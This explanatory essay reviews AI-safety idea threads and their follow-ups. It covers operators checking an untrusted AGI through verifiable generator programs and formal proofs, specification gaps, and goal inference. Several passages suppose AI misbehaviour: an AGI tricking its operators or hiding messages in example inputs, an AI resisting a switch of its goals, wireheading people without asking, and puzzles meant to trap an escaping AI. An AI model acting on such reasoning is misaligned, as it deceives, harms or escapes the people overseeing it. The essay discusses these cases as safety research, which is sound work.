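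O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess answers. They also suspect that errors introduced one document at a time do not produce a coherent false belief. Phlogiston and miasma were coherent theories, so the commenter's version might avoid the second problem. But an AI that believed in them would be bad at chemistry and medicine, where people have a lot to gain from AI. The invented programming language has the same weakness as the filter, because an AI that can program at all could learn a real language from its manual.

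### Programs that people can check

Suppose the operators of an AGI want to know whether a new machine will work. They ask the AGI for a program that generates the answer, in this case a physics simulator, rather than for the answer itself, and run the design through it. The AGI has to keep the program short, readable and limited to one job, and supply formal proofs about it where possible. The commenter reasons that a trick is harder to hide in such a program than in a bare answer.

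The operators then check the program by reading its code and testing it on real data that the AGI has never seen. A simulator of construction methods, for example, should give the right results for methods that builders have already used. The operators can also ask for several generators based on different principles and compare the results, or use some generators to look for faults in others. They can give copies of the AGI different information and see how the program changes. One suggestion was to have the simulator take a range of starting conditions, which would show where the machine's behaviour is predictable. If the design is for tiny machines, the operators would first test them in a sealed enclosure.

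Formal proof used to be the least practical of these checks. A formal proof about a program is a chain of logical steps from the code to a statement about everything the program can do, and a separate program, the proof checker, checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the language model try again, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. The checker is itself a small, verified program that a false proof has almost no chance of getting past, so people do not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

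In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Such work used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs, though testing can only try some of the possible inputs.

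Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of its internal checks. Testing could never show this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

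The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are as long as its title states, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. People won't read that many lines, but they don't have to, because the checker verifies the proofs.

People had written these libraries, and Claude supplied the proofs. With generators, an AGI that might want to trick its operators also writes the program. It cannot get an invalid proof past the checker, but it can offer a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the choice of that statement, called the specification, matters. Claude's proofs used a very simple specification, roughly that the program does not crash, which a library could meet even if it always calculated 2 + 2 as 5.

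To rule that out, someone has to write down what the program should do, and it is easy to omit a requirement. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the checker will accept a proof that it does.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification is now the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude restate a piece of software in formal terms and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show that the code is correct.

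Checking a specification is still less work than checking everything. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review carefully over dozens of rounds. This can mean reading a thousand lines for a complete cryptographic protocol, but it was much easier than checking each argument in the original paper by hand. Operators of an AGI could save work in the same way, as long as they read the specification themselves and do not take the AGI's word that it matches what they meant.

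A proof also depends on a model of the computer that runs the program. Claude's proofs are for a modelled RISC-V processor, which is comparatively simple. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof of a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are harder to model but much more common.

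The commenter also wanted a generator that predicts human behaviour, and better models of processors will not help with that. A proof could show that such a program always finishes and gives a probability between 0 and 1, but not that the probability is right, because nobody has a formal definition of how people behave. Reading the code may not help much either, since an accurate predictor of people would probably be a large neural network and not a short program. The remaining option is to test the program on data that the AGI has not seen. But the operators would want to know about something new, such as how people will react to the AGI's own plan, and a program that predicts past behaviour correctly could still get that wrong.

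Another comment proposes a format for proofs that allows vague concepts. Rules and examples would indicate what each concept covers, and some cases could count as neither inside nor outside it. The commenter admits that vague concepts would make such a proof less trustworthy.

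## What became of the ideas and of the format

Englander hoped that readers would take up the better ideas, but nobody was responsible for doing so. Apart from the 2026 EA Forum post on wireheading, no later work seems to credit the thread for an idea. Some comments connect to longer writing on LessWrong, but in each case at least part of it was online before the comment.

### Training to generalize

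One late commenter pasted in their own post, *Half-baked alignment idea*, a response to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities that had not drawn much attention the first time. The commenter wanted to know whether training can teach an AI to generalise, meaning to cope with material unlike anything it has trained on. This matters for safety because developers have to train an AI where its mistakes do little harm, and then rely on it where they could do a lot.

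In the author's example, a language model first learns to predict words in simple English, at a primary-school reading level. It then tries to predict words in advanced English many times, without learning anything in between. The designers adjust it only at the end, using its average score. They repeat this with French, Korean, Arabic and so on. If the method works, a model trained this way on thirty languages should be good at predicting advanced Hindi after reading only simple Hindi. The author imagined adding further levels on top, with easy and hard opponents in games, and with pictures of common objects and very specific ones, such as the interior of a 2006 Honda Accord.

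Someone who knew much more about machine learning read a draft and asked whether this was just ordinary training on advanced text, with one big update instead of many small ones. The objection is largely right. If *L*ᵢ is the model's loss on the *i*-th advanced passage, and its weights stay the same throughout the test, then

$$\nabla\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L_i$$

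where ∇ stands for the gradient, which tells training how to change the weights. The left side is the gradient of the average score. The right side is the average of the gradients from the separate passages, which is what ordinary training uses when it processes them as one batch. Holding back the updates until the end does not by itself teach a model to generalise.

The author replied that the model would have separate layers of weights. Simple text would change only the bottom layer, and the score on advanced text would change only a "meta" layer above it. That is a real difference, because the meta layer would then learn to make lessons from simple text carry over to advanced text. But a reader of the published post pointed out that this resembles an existing technique called meta-learning, and that the same problem recurs at a higher level, since the model is trained on one kind of change,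 from simple to advanced, and may not handle a kind it hasn't been trained on. The author conceded the point, which is serious for safety because an AI can't be trained through repeated trials of having the power to take over the world.

The person who read the draft also suggested the simpler experiment of pretraining a model on English, French, Mandarin and Hindi, training it to do certain tasks in the first three, and testing whether it could do them in Hindi. This person predicted that the model would have some success, and that the gap between Hindi and the other languages would shrink as models grew.

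The author had no machine learning experience beyond linear regression, a basic statistical method, so the post asks for a collaborator in a section headed "Anyone here know Python?" Nobody volunteered in the post's comments, and the copy in the thread got no replies. There is no sign that anyone ran the experiment.

### Finding a person in the AI's model of the world

Another comment, posted on 23 August 2022, is only a link to *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022). The comment appeared two months after the thread opened and probably within two days of the linked post's publication. *Finding Goals in the World Model* came out of a training programme for alignment researchers and builds on earlier work by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, so the thread had no obvious influence on it.

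The plan is for an AGI made of separate parts. One part, the world model, learns to predict what the AI will observe. Another searches for the actions whose predicted results score highest on a utility function. To get that function without writing it themselves, the designers use one tool to find the AI's human operator inside the world model and a second, the "Utiliscope", to infer what the operator wants from what the operator does or would do.

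Any behaviour fits many possible goals, so the Utiliscope gives each candidate utility function *U* a weight:

$$\text{weight}(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does better than the operator at } U)}$$

Here *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The top of the fraction gives more weight to simple goals, and the bottom gives more weight to goals the operator is good at achieving.

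Suppose the operator is a chess player who blunders away the queen on move 14. Say that the goal "wants to win" takes 20 bits to describe, and that one random policy in a million would do better at it than the player does. The goal "wants to win, and to lose the queen on move 14" fits the game more closely, so only one random policy in four million would do better, but it takes 40 bits. The extra 20 bits divide its weight by about a million, while the closer fit multiplies it by only four. The simple goal is therefore about 260,000 times as likely, and the Utiliscope treats losing the queen as a mistake. The researchers hope to handle people who are not fully rational in this way, and they tried the calculation on a toy example with a handful of policies and goals.

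Finding the operator is much harder. The researchers admit that it is unclear, even in principle, how to pick out all the computations inside a neural network. A tool that looks for anything good at achieving a simple goal might find a chess program, a thermometer or evolution. They end the post with reservations, including that AGI will probably not have this structure and that the main problem may be goals that arise by accident inside the AI's own parts.

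One comment on *Finding Goals in the World Model* raises a different problem. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people want it to wirehead them, leaving them in a blissful coma until they die. The AI gains 100 points for doing what they want and loses 100 for doing the opposite. Wireheading them at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points. Asking first and doing what they say is worth 100 (the commenter gives 60, but these payoffs make it 100). However, an AI that judges every outcome by its present best guess about human wishes will rate asking at only 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, because it expects a 40 per cent chance of being told not to do something it now rates highly. It will therefore wirehead them without asking.

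The commenter's remedy was to leave human wishes as a concept inside the world model, where the AI's understanding of them could improve, and have the planner consult it. The proposer of a utility function for actions, who may be the same person, had described a very similar idea in the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*. The proposer had also argued there that an AI does better by continuing to learn what people want than by fixing on its current best guess. The proposer thought it unlikely that an AI built to serve people's present wishes would rewrite itself to serve those wishes forever, because people today would not want it to.

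### The generators series

The comments about generators belong to a larger project. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022) was online by 22 June, the day before the thread opened. It is a dialogue between the author and an imaginary friend, who says, "My system 1 suspects I am about to hear some half-baked ideas." (System 1 is psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking.) The post and the comments use the same vocabulary: "generators" that are narrow, modular and verifiable, proofs that allow for "cluster-like concepts", and repeated warnings against running "suffering subroutines", parts of a program that might feel pain. The same person almost certainly wrote the series and the comments on generators, on proofs with vague concepts and on the council of AGIs.

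The generator idea therefore did not originate in the thread, but the later parts of the series are a documented follow-up if the authorship is right. A second part appeared on 9 July 2022. The author also drafted a third, about breaking long arguments into small pieces that people can judge one at a time, and planned an instalment on "siloed" AGIs, the council idea. The series page, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, still describes the series as ongoing.

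The reasoning behind generators is clearer in the series than in the comments. A superintelligent AI with bad goals would still be extremely good at producing answers that look right. Its operators should therefore ask for things that are hard to fake, such as a proof of a mathematical conjecture, and limit how the AI can express itself. An AI that checks code might highlight suspicious lines and supply example inputs, but not write explanations. The imaginary friend objects that an example input can be text, and so could carry a message.

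A reader of the first part raised the problem of specifications four years before Tolmach and Klaus did, and added that finding the right one seems especially hard to delegate to an unfriendly AI. The author's partial answer is to have other programs look for code that meets the same specification as the original but behaves differently. For the sorting program, this search would find the version that always returns an empty list, showing the operators that their specification was incomplete. It would presumably also find a great many differences that do not matter, and someone would have to go through them.

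The same reader advised the author to make huge cuts. The author took this in good humour, but reported that the second part was no shorter and that the draft of the third was "a bit of a monstrosity". Each idea in the thread takes up only a few paragraphs, so the comment is the better introduction for someone who only wants to know what a generator is.

Most of the other ideas have no visible follow-up. There is no sign that anybody built the AI that serves a cat, played the prisoner's dilemma with a false last round, or wrote the toy model of coarse arithmetic. The same goes for "philosophical landmines", innocent-looking puzzles that an AI would have to solve to escape and that would trap it in an almost endless computation. Their inventor wanted the good ones kept secret so that they would not end up in training data, and that secrecy would also make any follow-up hard to find.

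### Later threads and lists

Englander mentioned on the EA Forum that a follow-up might split AI safety from the other causes, but no second thread seems to have appeared. In 2025 someone else tried the format on both forums with *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not*. *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2* followed about a month later, because the host thought the first had gone well and AI was moving fast. The host invited people to post as many ideas as they liked and to downvote only trolling or spam.

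One proposal in the second thread was to have the makers of graphics chips and operating systems block dangerous AI models, using lists they could update. Another was to replace the chips with "non-agentic" ones, which would run a language model in a sealed environment and let out only text or pictures. The chip maker would then be responsible for the models on its chips, as Apple takes responsibility for its App Store. But letting out text is less safe than it seems, because an ordinary program outside the chip can turn the model into an agent by reading its text, carrying out the instructions in it and reporting back.

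One contributor to the first thread suggested language models with no identity or agency, which would answer questions factually and never speak as a person. Readers could get an impression of such a model by telling an existing one to play the role, though the contributor warned that it might still act as an agent later. Other contributors used the thread to point to their ongoing work, including a research direction on wise AI advisers and an alignment plan in a separate post. People had used the 2022 thread in the same way.

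Beginners' questions have had a clearer use than their ideas, because an FAQ can include a question once someone writes a good answer, while an idea needs someone to work on it. Englander had hoped that the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* could serve as an FAQ. The later monthly "All AGI safety questions welcome" threads contributed to Stampy, an FAQ founded by Rob Miles. Miles's videos were also the source of the stamp-collecting AI in the half-baked thread.

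A single author can also give ideas away by publishing a list. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) is a collection of mostly unpursued projects, including a public database of research questions that tracks progress on each, and another that records how many people are working on each proposed intervention. A reader who had been thinking along similar lines was keen to work on this and asked the author for a conversation. The message only expressed interest, but the reader knew whom to ask, and the author had already thought about which ideas to include.

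| Format | Who supplies the ideas | Who filters them | Where they go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* | Anyone | Readers, with votes and replies | Nowhere, unless a reader takes one up |
| Monthly question threads | Anyone, in the form of questions | Volunteers who write the answers | The Stampy FAQ |
| *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2* and its predecessor | Anyone | Readers, with few downvotes | Nowhere in particular |
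| *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* | One author | The author, before posting | A conversation with an interested reader |

### Is a low bar worth it?

One contributor to the thread was visiting the site for the first time and was unlikely to have started with a full post. The visitor suggested giving an AI several slightly different sets of goals, each reflecting a different creator, and switching between them at random. An AI pursuing one set of goals would have a reason to prevent the switch to the next. Regular readers would recognise this flaw, but nobody pointed it out to the visitor. Because the thread accepted undeveloped ideas, the visitor wrote this one down, as Englander wanted, but learned nothing from posting it.

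People can also learn from writing an idea down, whether or not anyone replies. The proposer of the action-based utility function found two serious faults in a plan while explaining it to someone else. But that depended on the other person asking, "How do you propose translating this into code?", and few ideas in the thread got such a good question.

Keeping half-baked ideas in a single thread limits how much of readers' time they waste, because anyone who dislikes them can skip the whole page. Wasted time is the usual complaint about a low bar. If a comment takes ten minutes to write and 200 people spend a minute each on it, the readers together spend twenty times as long as the writer. Englander chose a thread partly to avoid spamming the forum with separate posts.

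The 2025 host's approach makes votes less useful for finding the better comments, because if people hardly ever downvote, a bad idea and an unread one both stay near their starting score. But a newcomer can't learn from a low score why people disliked an idea. One participant in the second 2025 thread complained that the forum's setup, mainly mass downvoting, had scared away "many great safety researchers". The participant gave no good evidence that the researchers who left were great, but it is easy to believe that some people stopped posting. A one-line reply naming the flaw would help both newcomers and readers more than a downvote, if enough people were willing to write one.

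Repetition is harder to avoid. Two contributors to the half-baked thread remarked that someone had probably had their idea before. One proposed making an AI stop every 50 milliseconds so that people could inspect it, and the other proposed having an AI create a human mind on its own hardware. Neither seems to have checked, and nobody supplied a link. People have kept reinventing the wireheading trap for the same reason. The databases proposed in the 2026 list would help if somebody kept them up to date.

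Nobody in these threads was responsible for testing the ideas, although some need only a small experiment. In 2022 the person who wrote the generalisation post had to hope for a volunteer who knew Python. Today they could ask an AI coding agent to write the program, but they would still have to decide what to measure and which result would count against the idea. The reader who suggested the Hindi experiment had already specified both in two sentences.
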